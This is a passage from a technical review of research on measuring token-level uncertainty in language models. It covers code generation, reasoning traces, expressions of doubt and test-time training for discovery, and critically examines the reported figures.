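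When "malachite" comes up again a paragraph later, the model can copy it. If "mal" now has a probability of 0.95 and one alternative has the rest, the entropy at the first piece falls from 2.75 to 0.29 bits. The in-context learning test of Ahdritz and colleagues simulates this by putting a possible answer in the context and then repeating the prompt. In that test, entropy tended to fall more at positions with epistemic labels than at aleatoric-like ones. This is indirect evidence about ordinary second mentions, because the grammar around the word has usually changed by then.

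A confident second mention doesn't show that the model has learned the fact. If it wrote "azurite" the first time, it can copy that name just as confidently when it's wrong as when it's right. To check a text for missing knowledge, it's therefore better to look at the first mention of each name, because an average over all mentions would underestimate how much is missing.

### Code

Fragments of source code were among the most predictable tokens in the reasoning traces that Wang and colleagues studied. Whole programs are also mostly predictable. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) used a seven-billion-parameter model at T = 1 to measure entropy at more than 210,000 positions in Verilog, a hardware description language. Entropy was below 0.15 (presumably nats) at over 80% of them. In Wang and colleagues' reasoning traces, the 80th percentile was 0.672 nats, more than four times as high.

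The most predictable Verilog tokens belonged to module headers, port lists and white space, which the grammar or the specification largely fixes. Entropy was highest at tokens such as "always", "if", "assign" and "posedge", which determine when a circuit acts and under what conditions. Shi and Gao interpret this as uncertainty about meaning rather than wording. They are probably right for many conditions, but either "assign" or "always" can often describe the same simple circuit, and in those cases the choice is a matter of style.

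### AdaDec

*AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoding method that focuses on the few uncertain positions in a program. The method first learns an entropy threshold for each model. The model processes reference solutions to programming problems, and a logistic regression uses the entropy at each position to predict whether the reference token was the model's first choice. For a DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters, the reference token was the first choice at 89% of positions. The thresholds ranged from 0.62 to 1.32 across models.

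The model then writes code as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy at the next position. If it is at or below the threshold, write the most likely token.
2. If it is above the threshold, pause and take the three most likely tokens. Extend each of them greedily by up to five tokens.
3. Average the log-probabilities along each of these short continuations, and write the candidate with the highest average.

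In the first version of the paper, the method paused at 3.95% to 11.88% of steps across eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The final version tested nine models in the same size range on three benchmarks, and the method paused at 0.85% to 12.17% of steps, with an average of 6.75%.

The next table shows the average gain over greedy decoding in the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. Beam search, the main alternative, keeps three candidate texts at every step.

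| Benchmark | AdaDec (points) | Beam search (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| MBPP+ | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| DevEval | 4.5 | 1.5 |

He and colleagues conclude that looking ahead only at uncertain positions works better than doing so everywhere. It is faster. On DevEval, which uses problems from larger software projects, AdaDec added 7.5 seconds per problem and beam search added 24.6. The advantage in accuracy is less consistent. On HumanEval+, AdaDec beat beam search with four models, lost with four and tied with one.

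About 80% of the total gain on MBPP+ came from the four Qwen3 models. With greedy decoding, the 8B model solved only 29% of those problems, compared with 38% for the 1.7B model. This suggests that the larger model did poorly under greedy decoding for some reason other than difficult programming decisions. He et al. mention that greedy decoding can fall into repetitive loops, which a change at almost any uncertain position might break.

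### What stands at the uncertain positions

To see where programs go wrong, He and colleagues compared failed solutions by the 6.7B model with reference solutions and marked the token where each failed solution departed from the correct logic. The median entropy was 1.26 at these 46 "drift points" and 0.03 at the other 2,889 positions.

He et al. describe the keywords that begin a line as highly uncertain, because the right choice depends on what the program will do next. For example, "for" begins a loop and "return" ends the function. Drift points can also fall within a line, as when the model wrote ">" where the reference had ">=".

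He and colleagues removed all variable and function names before comparing the programs, and they acknowledge that their method may therefore miss errors such as a call to the wrong function. Entropy also misses some of the errors they did find. This model's entropy threshold was 1.13, but a quarter of its drift points had an entropy of 0.63 or less, so AdaDec would not have paused at those points.

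One AdaDec example shows how hard it is to classify the uncertainty. The task was to check whether a dictionary's keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings. After the code that collected the keys, the next token had an entropy of 2.20, and "if" and "all" were among the top three candidates. Greedy decoding produced a program that defined a variable called "all_lower" and crashed when a key was a number. AdaDec chose "if" and produced a program that first checked that every key was a string.

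The token "all" was acceptable, though, because the same line could have continued with a check for strings and worked. The choice of opening was therefore at least partly aleatoric, and the error was the missing check later in the line. Pausing at an uncertain position can help a model avoid a bug even if the token it rejects there is acceptable.

Names in code vary in the same way. A programmer can call a new variable "total", "result" or "s" without changing what the program does, so uncertainty about the name is mostly aleatoric. Later references have to repeat the chosen name, and He and colleagues describe them as fairly predictable. An existing library function, however, already has a name and a fixed order of arguments. Once the model's choice of function is settled, uncertainty about the function's name is epistemic, and the documentation would remove it.

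*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* uses a similar division for network configurations. It treats high entropy at a parameter as a sign that the user left a value open, and high entropy at a keyword as uncertainty about the task or the manufacturer's syntax. The distinction is useful because asking the user could settle a missing value, while checking a manual could settle the syntax.

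A less common programming language should produce more epistemic uncertainty. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared code for graphics processors in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used programming platform, with code in TVM IR, a much more specialised format that a compiler uses internally. Average entropy was higher for TVM IR for all seven operations and both models. The models could have been less certain because they had seen less TVM IR, but the paper says the experiment does not identify the cause. TVM IR might also allow more ways to write the same operation.

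### Uncertain tokens and programs that fail

If a few decisions determine whether a program works, entropy at the most uncertain tokens should predict failure better than the average entropy over all tokens. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested this by averaging the five highest token entropies in each program. With a Qwen3 model for code, this top-five average predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69 in four programming languages, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for the average over all tokens.

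It also matters which tokens are uncertain. With another Qwen3 model, the five highest entropies scored 0.716 when taken only from code and 0.375 when taken only from comments. A score near 0.5 would mean that entropy was unrelated to whether the program worked, so the low score for comments means that working programs tended to have more uncertain comments. This is unexpected, since a comment's entropy could reflect the many ways to phrase it. Using both gave 0.728, slightly better than code alone.

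These scores are far from reliable, and the same measure averaged only 0.588 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that the entropies of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily, whether it averaged over all positions or only the top 10%. Many failing programs had low entropy almost throughout. A model can misunderstand the task and then write the wrong program with low entropy, much as it can finish the word "azurite".

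### Rare terms and new programs

The results on rare words also show that a model can have epistemic uncertainty about words that were in its training data. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, but the smaller ones learned less from the rare words in it and remained worse at predicting them.

A new program can be the opposite case. At AdaDec's average rate, a program of 200 tokens has about 13 positions where the method pauses. If three tokens are reasonable at each, there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible programs. Many would differ only in style, but a training corpus is unlikely to contain the exact one the model writes. At the other 187 positions, the model writes its most probable token. A new program may not even need the 13 uncertain positions, since one that reads a newly invented file format may follow almost line by line from the specification.

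## Uncertainty along a reasoning trace: mistakes and expressed doubt

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398 instead of 408, then doubles its result to get 796. It may have been unsure of the digits of 398, but it can be nearly certain of 796 because the doubling is correct, even though 796 is also wrong. For this reason, *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) treats only the first wrong step of a solution as a likely sign of uncertainty.

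A score for a whole solution, such as TokUR's, can suggest that the solution contains a mistake but not where it is. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (ICML 2026) follows uncertainty from token to token. It estimates epistemic uncertainty using only the gradient of the chosen token's probability, so it needs no ensemble.

### The gradient-based estimate

The gradient g of a token's probability p has one entry for each weight in the model, the rate at which p changes with that weight. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the squared norm of the gradient, ‖g‖², which is the sum of the squares of its entries. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier derive this estimate from the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the variance of p over all plausible weights.

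The derivation makes two approximations. The first treats p as a straight-line function of the weights θ near their trained values θ*:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*)

The variance of p is then gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Σ describes how far each weight could move while the model still fits the training data, and which weights would move together. For a model with eight billion weights, Σ has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. The second approximation therefore assumes that Σ is isotropic, so all the weights are equally uncertain and vary independently. If each weight has variance σ², the variance of p is σ²‖g‖². Because σ² is unknown, the method uses ‖g‖² alone.

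For a model with two weights and g = (0.3, −0.4), the estimate is (0.09 + 0.16)σ² = 0.25σ². If the training data fixed the second weight exactly, the true variance would be only 0.09σ², so the estimate would be almost three times too high. The isotropic assumption discards all information about which weights the data constrain, so the estimate measures only sensitivity to small changes in the weights, much like TokUR's.

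Leaving out σ² also limits how the estimates can be used, because its value differs between models. They can be used to rank positions within a model, but not to compare two models or to calculate what share of the uncertainty is epistemic. A classifier trained on estimates from three models to predict whether answers were correct did no better than chance on a fourth model.

They defend the isotropic estimate by arguing that the alternatives may be worse. Developers rarely release a language model's training data, so anyone who wants a better Σ has to estimate it from other text, which introduces its own bias. They tested this on a small classifier of newsgroup posts whose training data they had. The isotropic estimate ranked posts almost the same way as the estimate from the full training data, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Estimates of Σ from only one group of topics had rank correlations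 of 0.920 to 0.962. On toy classification problems, where they could sample the plausible weights directly, the rank correlation with the true variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

The estimate has another property that matters for finding mistakes. Let ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of the token. By the chain rule,

‖∇p‖² = [p(1 − p)]² × ‖∇ℓ‖²

The first factor is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so a token at 0.99 scores about 640 times lower than one at 0.5, unless its log-odds are much more sensitive to the weights. The estimate is therefore almost bound to be low where the model is confident, even if the model is wrong. It detected errors in short factual answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.52 across four models on TriviaQA.

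### Uncertainty profiles of whole traces

*Tracing Uncertainty* calculates three series along each trace: the entropy, the product p(1 − p) for the chosen token, and the squared gradient norm. It calls the first two aleatoric, but both come from a single model, so they also include uncertainty from whatever that model has not learned. The study computes each series once for the next token and once for the model's final answer.

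It then reduces each of the six series to five numbers: the averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line through the series, and how well that line fits. These 30 numbers form the trace's profile. A simple classifier, usually logistic regression, learns to predict from the profile whether the final answer is correct.

The researchers ran five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems with unusual wording. All the models used greedy decoding. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression with the full profile, with only the next-token entropy series, and with only the next-token epistemic series.

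| Model | GSM8K, full | GSM8K, entropy | GSM8K, epistemic | ProntoQA, full | ProntoQA, entropy | ProntoQA, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.757 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.738 | 0.519 | 0.544 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.504 |
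| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.528 |

The profiles work fairly well on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, they work well for only one model and are close to chance for two. GSM8K is an old benchmark that the models have probably seen in training, and the researchers suggest that ProntoQA may better represent unfamiliar problems. If so, the weaker ProntoQA results are more relevant to new reasoning.

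The paper reports that the epistemic series predicted correctness slightly less well than the aleatoric ones. This is true on average, but the results varied by dataset and model. On GSM8K, the epistemic series predicted correctness better than entropy for three of the five models, and for both Llama models it did almost as well alone as the full profile. Its average is lower mainly because it barely predicted correctness for Qwen3. On ProntoQA, it did worse than entropy for every model.

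With only the first 300 tokens of each GSM8K trace, the AUROC still reached 0.801. The researchers conclude that one could stop a failing solution early. This seems plausible for models that write long traces, but models without reasoning training often finish a grade-school problem within a few hundred tokens, so 300 tokens may be most of their solution.

Uncertainty generally fell more steeply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The exception was epistemic uncertainty about the next token, which fell more steeply in incorrect traces for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The paper is inconsistent about whether the decline is straighter in correct or incorrect traces, and its detailed results show that this depends on the model. It also has no baseline that uses only trace length. This matters because wrong solutions tend to be longer, and if the slope is per token, the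 same fall in uncertainty over twice as many tokens gives half the slope.

Other work disagrees about how much the shape of the curve matters. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that the level of token uncertainty predicted failure better than the shape of the curve did. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues show that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions by two Qwen models on AIME 2024.

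### Less support for the steps, more for the answer

In most models, incorrect traces had higher epistemic uncertainty about the next token than correct ones, but lower epistemic uncertainty about the final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty* suggests that when a model fails, it takes steps that its training gives little support for, but arrives at a wrong answer close to its training data.

A small gradient is weak evidence for this idea. *An Isotropic Approach* itself warns against equating epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training data. Answer length could also explain the lower scores. For an answer of several tokens, the method averages the gradients before taking the squared norm. If the gradients of T tokens point in unrelated directions, the result is about 1/T of the typical value for one token, so doubling the length of an answer roughly halves its score. For the models without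 a separate reasoning section, the "answer" is the entire last paragraph. If wrong solutions tend to end with longer paragraphs, their answers would get lower epistemic scores even if the model knew no more about them.

### Looking for the wrong step

The study's one worked example compares two solutions by Qwen3 to versions of a dice problem. In both, Qwen3 correctly finds probabilities of 50% and 25% and considers two readings of "how much more likely". In the first solution it takes the difference and gives the expected answer, 25%, while in the second it takes the ratio and answers 200%. Epistemic uncertainty rises to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens at the sentence where Qwen3 settles on the ratio.

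The correct solution also has a peak where it settles on the difference. The peaks seem to mark the decision, and the two curves alone do not show which decision was wrong. The largest peaks in both traces are at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, which the researchers attribute to formatting. The wording of the problem was also arguably ambiguous, so the model may not have lacked any knowledge.

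*InfoDensity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with entropy. It measured how much each step changed the model's average entropy per token, and compared correct steps with the first wrong step in incorrect solutions. The changes overlapped too much to identify errors from a single step, although the entropy curves of whole correct and incorrect solutions did differ. High uncertainty at one position is a reason to check a step, but weak evidence that the step is wrong.

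### How researchers choose words of doubt

Reasoning models often write "Wait, is that correct?" in the middle of a solution. These words are tokens that the model has learned to write, whereas epistemic uncertainty is a property of its predictions, so the words may not reflect the uncertainty at that point. A model can write "maybe" with a probability of 0.99, or make a poorly supported claim without any hedge.

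Researchers call such words "epistemic tokens", although nobody chose them by measuring epistemic uncertainty. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find places where four reasoning models corrected themselves without first reaching an obvious contradiction, and to extract the phrase that expressed the doubt. "Wait" occurred in 73% of the cases and "maybe" in 33%. They chose nine words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check".

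*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second study by largely the same team, added "likely" to the list. It checked the list against more than 99,000 expressions of doubt that GPT-5 had extracted from 9,600 traces by eight models. The ten words covered 75% to 93% of the most common expressions, depending on the model family, but left out "I think" and "not sure". Models also differ in which expressions they use most. "Perhaps" was the most common expression in OLMo's traces but made up only 3% in Qwen3's. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore builds a separate list for each model and compares the model's hedging words with its checking words.

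### What happens when training suppresses doubt

In self-distillation, one copy of a model is the teacher and another is the student. The teacher is given extra information, such as a correct solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities without it. This can shorten and improve reasoning, but it often made mathematical reasoning worse, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the loss of words that express doubt.

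They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 100 problems that it solved only sometimes. Without help, it wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per problem, including 182.5 doubt words. With a full solution in the prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens, including 8.8 doubt words. The rate fell from 14 to 4.7 doubt words per thousand tokens, so the model did hedge less, but most of the drop in the number of doubt words came from shorter outputs.

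They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions, either unaided or aided. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided solutions, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The aided solutions lacked doubt, but they also lacked most of the searching that the model needs when it isn't given the answer.

A more direct experiment penalised the ten words during GRPO training, even in successful solutions. The model's answers became shorter and its performance fell, though less than under self-distillation. The team calls this causal evidence. It is evidence that the penalty does harm, but any penalty on frequent words could shorten the search, and "check" and "might" have uses unrelated to doubt. A fair test would also penalise ten other equally common words.

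In the other study, Kim and colleagues blocked the nine words while two models were writing, and performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote phrases such as "hold on" instead. Fine-tuning on 800 traces that contained no expressed doubt seemed to lower performance far more. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 80% to 43% on AIME 2024. However, the 80% came from sampling, and the same model scored 50% with greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues used greedy decoding to test their fine-tuned models in a related experiment. If they did so here too, the comparable fall is from 50% to 43%, or from 15 solved problems to 13.

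Doubt words are not always useful. On chemistry questions of only six types, self-distillation reduced them and raised accuracy. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning on doubt words also varies. In the self-distillation study, GRPO increased them in one reasoning model and reduced them in another. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning markedly suppressed self-correction phrases on AIME 2025.

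### Whether expressed doubt matches measured uncertainty

In Kim and colleagues' self-distillation study, entropy averaged 1.34 at doubt words and 0.385 over all positions. Doubt words therefore tend to appear where the model is uncertain about the next token. But so do many connectives, and the uncertainty may only be about whether to write "Wait" or carry on. Neither this study nor the other studies of doubt words covered here measured epistemic uncertainty at these positions.

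Models also express more doubt on harder problems. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote "perhaps" more than three times as often as a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. These are counts per solution, and solutions to hard problems are longer, so the rate per token may differ less.

Expressed doubt is an imprecise warning of an actual mistake. Kim and colleagues sampled 320 traces in which a model expressed doubt without an obvious error. GPT-5 judged that the reasoning had gone wrong in only 24.4% of cases, averaged over four models. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reasoning had gone wrong at other moments. Doubt would be a useful warning if that rate were 5%, but useless if it were 25%.

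d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied more than a million traces, mostly from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They looked for changes of strategy that came with words such as "wait". On mathematics problems, traces with such a change were right 14.4% of the time, and the others 32.7%. Part of the gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems. After adjusting for the problem, it shrank from 18 percentage points to 8.

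Traces with higher average entropy were more likely to contain a change of strategy in cryptic crosswords, but less likely to in mathematics. Both results are consistent with high entropy at doubt words, because a trace can have low average entropy and still have high entropy at "Wait". Doubt words are therefore a poor measure of a whole trace's uncertainty.

Expressions of doubt can help even when they don't reflect the model's own uncertainty. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model answer each mathematics problem again with a prompt to reconsider, whether or not it had shown any doubt. Accuracy rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong, and the gains were larger where entropy had been high. Kim and colleagues cut failed solutions short and inserted a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?", which led to the right answer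 in around 15% of cases. The researchers chose where to put these sentences, so they cannot have reported the model's uncertainty, and they helped because of what the model wrote next.

Asking models to rate their confidence numerically, instead of relying on their words, does not solve the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) asked four models to rate each step and the chance that the whole solution was still on track. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being valid given the ones before, the chance that all ten are valid is about 60%. The models' ratings of the whole solution hardly fell, though, and stayed close to their ratings of the latest step. They separated steps before the first error from those after it with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60.

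### Confident errors

Some wrong answers follow a trace with little uncertainty of any kind. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested models that reason in text about images. One task asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whether an object appeared in a photograph. It wrongly said yes 34 times, and in 11 of them the average entropy of its reasoning was below the median for correct yes answers. On a harder set with visual illusions and edited images, the same was true of 14 of 129 wrong yes answers. Singal describes these traces as quick commitments to a wrong answer.

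They were a minority. Wrong yes answers generally followed longer and more uncertain reasoning than correct ones, with an average of 74 tokens versus 60 on the first test. Entropy in the trace predicted which yes answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.647. Entropy at the answer scored 0.492, which is no better than chance, although it scored 0.899 for a version of the model that answers without reasoning. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer, right or wrong, before this model gives it. In a second model family, entropy at the answer still scored 0.716, so the loss of signal there probably depends on training.

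The gradient-based estimate would be unlikely to catch the confident errors, because it is nearly always low where the model is confident.

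## Do new reasoning steps carry higher epistemic uncertainty?

The argument that they do has four parts:

1. A new step lies where the training data are thin.
2. Thin data leave the model's weights undetermined there, so many different weights fit the data equally well.
3. Models with those different weights disagree about the next token at that step.
4. The usual estimators measure that disagreement.

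Riaz and colleagues rely on this argument most directly. Their system, UG-TTT, trains a language model on a single research problem and rewards disagreement among its five adapters, which they take as a sign of sparse training data. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar intuition, that a model is confident about familiar patterns of reasoning and uncertain about new ones.

"New" has to mean new to the training data here, because the argument starts from that data. All four parts of the argument also have to hold for the same step. If each part held for 80% of new steps, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41%.

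### New results from familiar parts

UG-TTT builds on an earlier system, TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. TTT-Discover asks a model to improve on its own earlier solutions to one problem, then trains it on the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

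log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward and β sets how much the best attempts count. At β = 5, a model that always scores 1 gets a value of 5. A model that scores 3 in one attempt out of ten and 0 in the rest gets 12.7, although its average reward is only 0.3.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a discovery by definition requires ideas beyond the training data and beyond what humanity knows. But they formally define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best known one, which is a much weaker requirement.

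In one of its discoveries, TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In this problem, the numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two equal sets, and for each difference k, we count the pairs with one number from each set that differ by k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a fraction of n. The program that found the new bound combined gradient descent, random hill climbing and simulated annealing, which are all textbook methods, so probably few of the steps that led to the bound were new.

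The same model also beat the old record without any training on the problem, when the best of 25,600 independent samples reached 0.380906. So the model could already write a record-breaking solution, but only rarely. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) explores this possibility on the same problems by updating a memory while keeping the weights fixed.

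A defender can reply that the combination is new even if its parts are familiar, so the data on the combination are still thin. Dai and colleagues provide some mathematics that helps to test this reply. They train several "value heads", small output layers that each predict the final reward of a half-written solution. They prove that in a simple linear model, the heads' disagreement about a step estimates

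√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ is a list of the step's features. Λ adds up φφᵀ over all past steps, plus a constant times the identity matrix. This is a good theoretical reason to expect thin data to cause disagreement.

But suppose the constant is 1, and the model was trained on 99 steps that use induction and 99 others that use a certain substitution, with none that use both. The formula gives √(1/100) = 0.1 for induction alone and 1 for a technique absent from the training data. For the first step that combines induction with the substitution, it gives √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. On this scale, the new combination is only slightly more uncertain than either familiar part, because a linear model's prediction for the combination is determined by the data on each part.

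Language models are not linear, and data on each part may not be enough for them to handle the parts in combination, as Qu's experiments with combined operations showed. Those experiments don't show whether variants of Qu's models would have disagreed or all made the same mistake.

### Variants that extrapolate alike

Different weights can lead to the same prediction even if the data leave the weights undetermined. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* tests 24 image classifiers on pictures of house numbers after training them only on photographs of animals and vehicles. Kirsch sorted the classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and compared the averages. The averages differed less when the groups were larger, although no classifier had learned anything about house numbers. If a large network acts like such an average, several large networks could make similar predictions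 about a new reasoning step even if none of them had learned anything about steps of that kind.

The best reply comes from the same paper. The claim about new steps requires only more disagreement at new steps than at familiar ones. In an experiment with networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less about everything, but their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better. With the groups of photograph classifiers, however, the separation slowly got worse. These tests are also much easier than separating new steps from familiar ones, because a shirt looks nothing like a digit, whereas a new step in a proof uses the same symbols and rules as the steps around it.

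Dai and colleagues have the closest evidence from a language model. Disagreement among their value heads fell during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on other competition problems or difficult science questions. They conclude that disagreement is higher on inputs that were less common in training.

The argument predicts this result, but the comparison is between whole collections of questions, which also differ in subject and difficulty. The heads also predict rewards rather than tokens. The fall during training may not show that the heads learned to predict the reward, because value heads that share a network and much of their data could converge anyway, as adapters trained together do.

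### The choice before the new content

A model can be uncertain about whether to try an unusual method but confident when writing it out. Riaz and colleagues describe a case like this on AC2, a problem about step functions. The best program from UG-TTT imports a ready-made optimiser, "differential_evolution", from the standard scientific library SciPy. The best baseline program codes its own evolutionary search. Riaz and colleagues report that the adapters disagreed most at the import statement and the function name, and least inside the body of either program, but they give no figures.

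*GlimpRouter* (2026) reports a similar pattern for entropy. In more than 10 million tokens of reasoning from three models, the entropy at a step's first token identified difficult steps better than the step's average entropy did.

One can defend the claim by counting the choice between SciPy and a hand-written search as the start of the new step. That seems reasonable, and it suits UG-TTT, which uses only the tokens with the most disagreement between adapters. But the token where the adapters disagree here may not be new in any useful sense, since many programs in the training data import something from SciPy. A hand-written search is also an acceptable continuation, so this looks like aleatoric uncertainty that becomes disagreement because the adapters tend to produce different continuations, much as two variants might begin the same statement with "France" or "Paris".

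One of the two choices scores better on this problem, and the model hasn't learned which. Riaz and colleagues could cite this gap in its knowledge in reply, but the estimator can't detect that gap specifically, because it would give the same result if both choices scored equally well.

The decisive choice can also come much earlier, because UG-TTT's model writes a reasoning trace before its program. If the model has already written in the trace that SciPy's optimiser is the best option, the import statement is easy to predict, and any uncertainty is in the sentence where the model made the plan.

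### How UG-TTT creates and rewards disagreement

The estimators can only measure disagreement among the variants that someone has made. UG-TTT shows how much depends on this. It scores solutions as follows:

1. Five adapters on Qwen3-8B take turns to write eight solutions from the same starting point.
2. All five adapters process every solution, and a program calculates their ensemble disagreement at each token.
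3. For each solution, the program averages the disagreement over the 7% of tokens where it is highest. Call this average U.
4. It subtracts the mean U of the eight solutions and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised score z.
5. It adds γ × m × z to the solution's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it. Here m is the average size of the eight advantages, and γ is the strength of the bonus.

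The value of γ grows as the eight rewards become more alike, up to 1. If γ is 0.2 and m is 0.5, a solution two standard deviations above the mean gains 0.2. The bonus applies to the whole solution, so training reinforces its brackets and line breaks along with the contested tokens.

Riaz and colleagues chose 7% because *AdaDec* paused at roughly 4% to 12% of positions when writing code. But *AdaDec* selects positions by total entropy, so its pause rate is weak evidence of how many tokens involve missing knowledge.

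The adapters all train on the same solutions, so the training method has to keep them from becoming too similar. Riaz and colleagues stack the matrices that the adapters apply to their input and reward a large nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. Suppose there are two adapters, each with a single row of length 1. If the rows point in the same direction, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, for a sum of 1.41. If the rows are perpendicular, both values are 1 and the sum is 2. Maximising the sum therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different parts of the input.

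On the circle-packing problem, average disagreement in the last epoch was 0.022 with this regulariser and 0.0000066 without it. That is a more than 3,000-fold difference, although both runs used the same pre-trained base model. A single disagreement figure is therefore a very poor measure of how much the model knows. Even the larger figure is small. If the unit is nats, it is about the disagreement between two variants when one gives a token a probability of 40% and the other gives it 60%. The maximum for five adapters is 1.61.

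The regulariser doesn't use the training data, so it pushes the adapters apart even where the data determine the answer. It can also grow without making the adapters more different, since doubling every entry of the matrices doubles the nuclear norm. Riaz and colleagues prove that perpendicular adapters are optimal only when the size of the matrices is fixed, and their training does not fix it.

A decent reply is that every adapter still has to earn rewards and stay close to the base model, so the adapters can differ only where those constraints allow it. Riaz and colleagues say that the adapters agree on indentation, brackets and keywords, as one would expect. If all five also solve the problem about equally well, they meet the usual condition for an ensemble.

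*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) creates variants in a way that more closely reflects the idea of thin data. It gives each adapter a different random weighting of the solutions, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so each adapter ignores about 37% of the solutions and counts some others twice or more. Leaving some solutions out changes little when many support the same prediction, so the adapters' predictions differ more where few do.

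On molecular design tasks, Menet and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between this ensemble's uncertainty and its squared error. This is good evidence that well-made variants can measure missing knowledge. But the uncertainty was about the reward of a whole molecule. The weighting also used only data from the run itself, so the estimate leaves out what the model failed to learn in pre-training.

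### What UG-TTT achieved

Riaz and colleagues tested UG-TTT on four problems from the TTT-Discover paper. The goal in AC1 and AC2 is to find step functions that prove bounds in two inequalities, and the goal in CP26 is to fit 26 circles in a unit square with the largest possible total radius. The fourth is Erdős's overlap problem. Each run produced 384 solutions over six epochs.

They also used text patterns to sort the correct solutions into families by type of algorithm, and calculated the entropy of the mix of families in the last epoch. This entropy measures variety among solutions and is not calculated from next-token probabilities. The last two columns show how many of the 30 best solutions used the same approach as the winning one.

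| Problem | Best score, baseline | Best score, UG-TTT | Family entropy, baseline (bits) | Family entropy, UG-TTT (bits) | Winning approach, baseline | Winning approach, UG-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 0.6381 | 0.6406 | 0.70 | 1.71 | 1 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| AC2 | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| CP26 | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 1 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Erdős | 2.6174 | 2.6167 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

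Higher scores are better on all four. UG-TTT improved three of them by 0.2% to 0.4% and came within 0.03% on the fourth. The difference in variety is much larger. An entropy of 1.71 bits corresponds to an even mix of 3.3 families, and 0.70 bits to 1.6.

On the Erdős problem, UG-TTT's best solution started from a sine wave. None of the baseline's correct solutions did, yet the baseline scored slightly higher. On CP26, the winning solution placed the circles in uneven rows, as did 22.4% of UG-TTT's correct solutions and 17.6% of the baseline's. The baseline found this approach but scored lower with it. Only the AC1 and AC2 results are consistent with a rare approach leading to a better score. The baseline used the winning approaches in 3.0% and 0.9% of its correct solutions, and UG-TTT in 28.0% and 21.6%.

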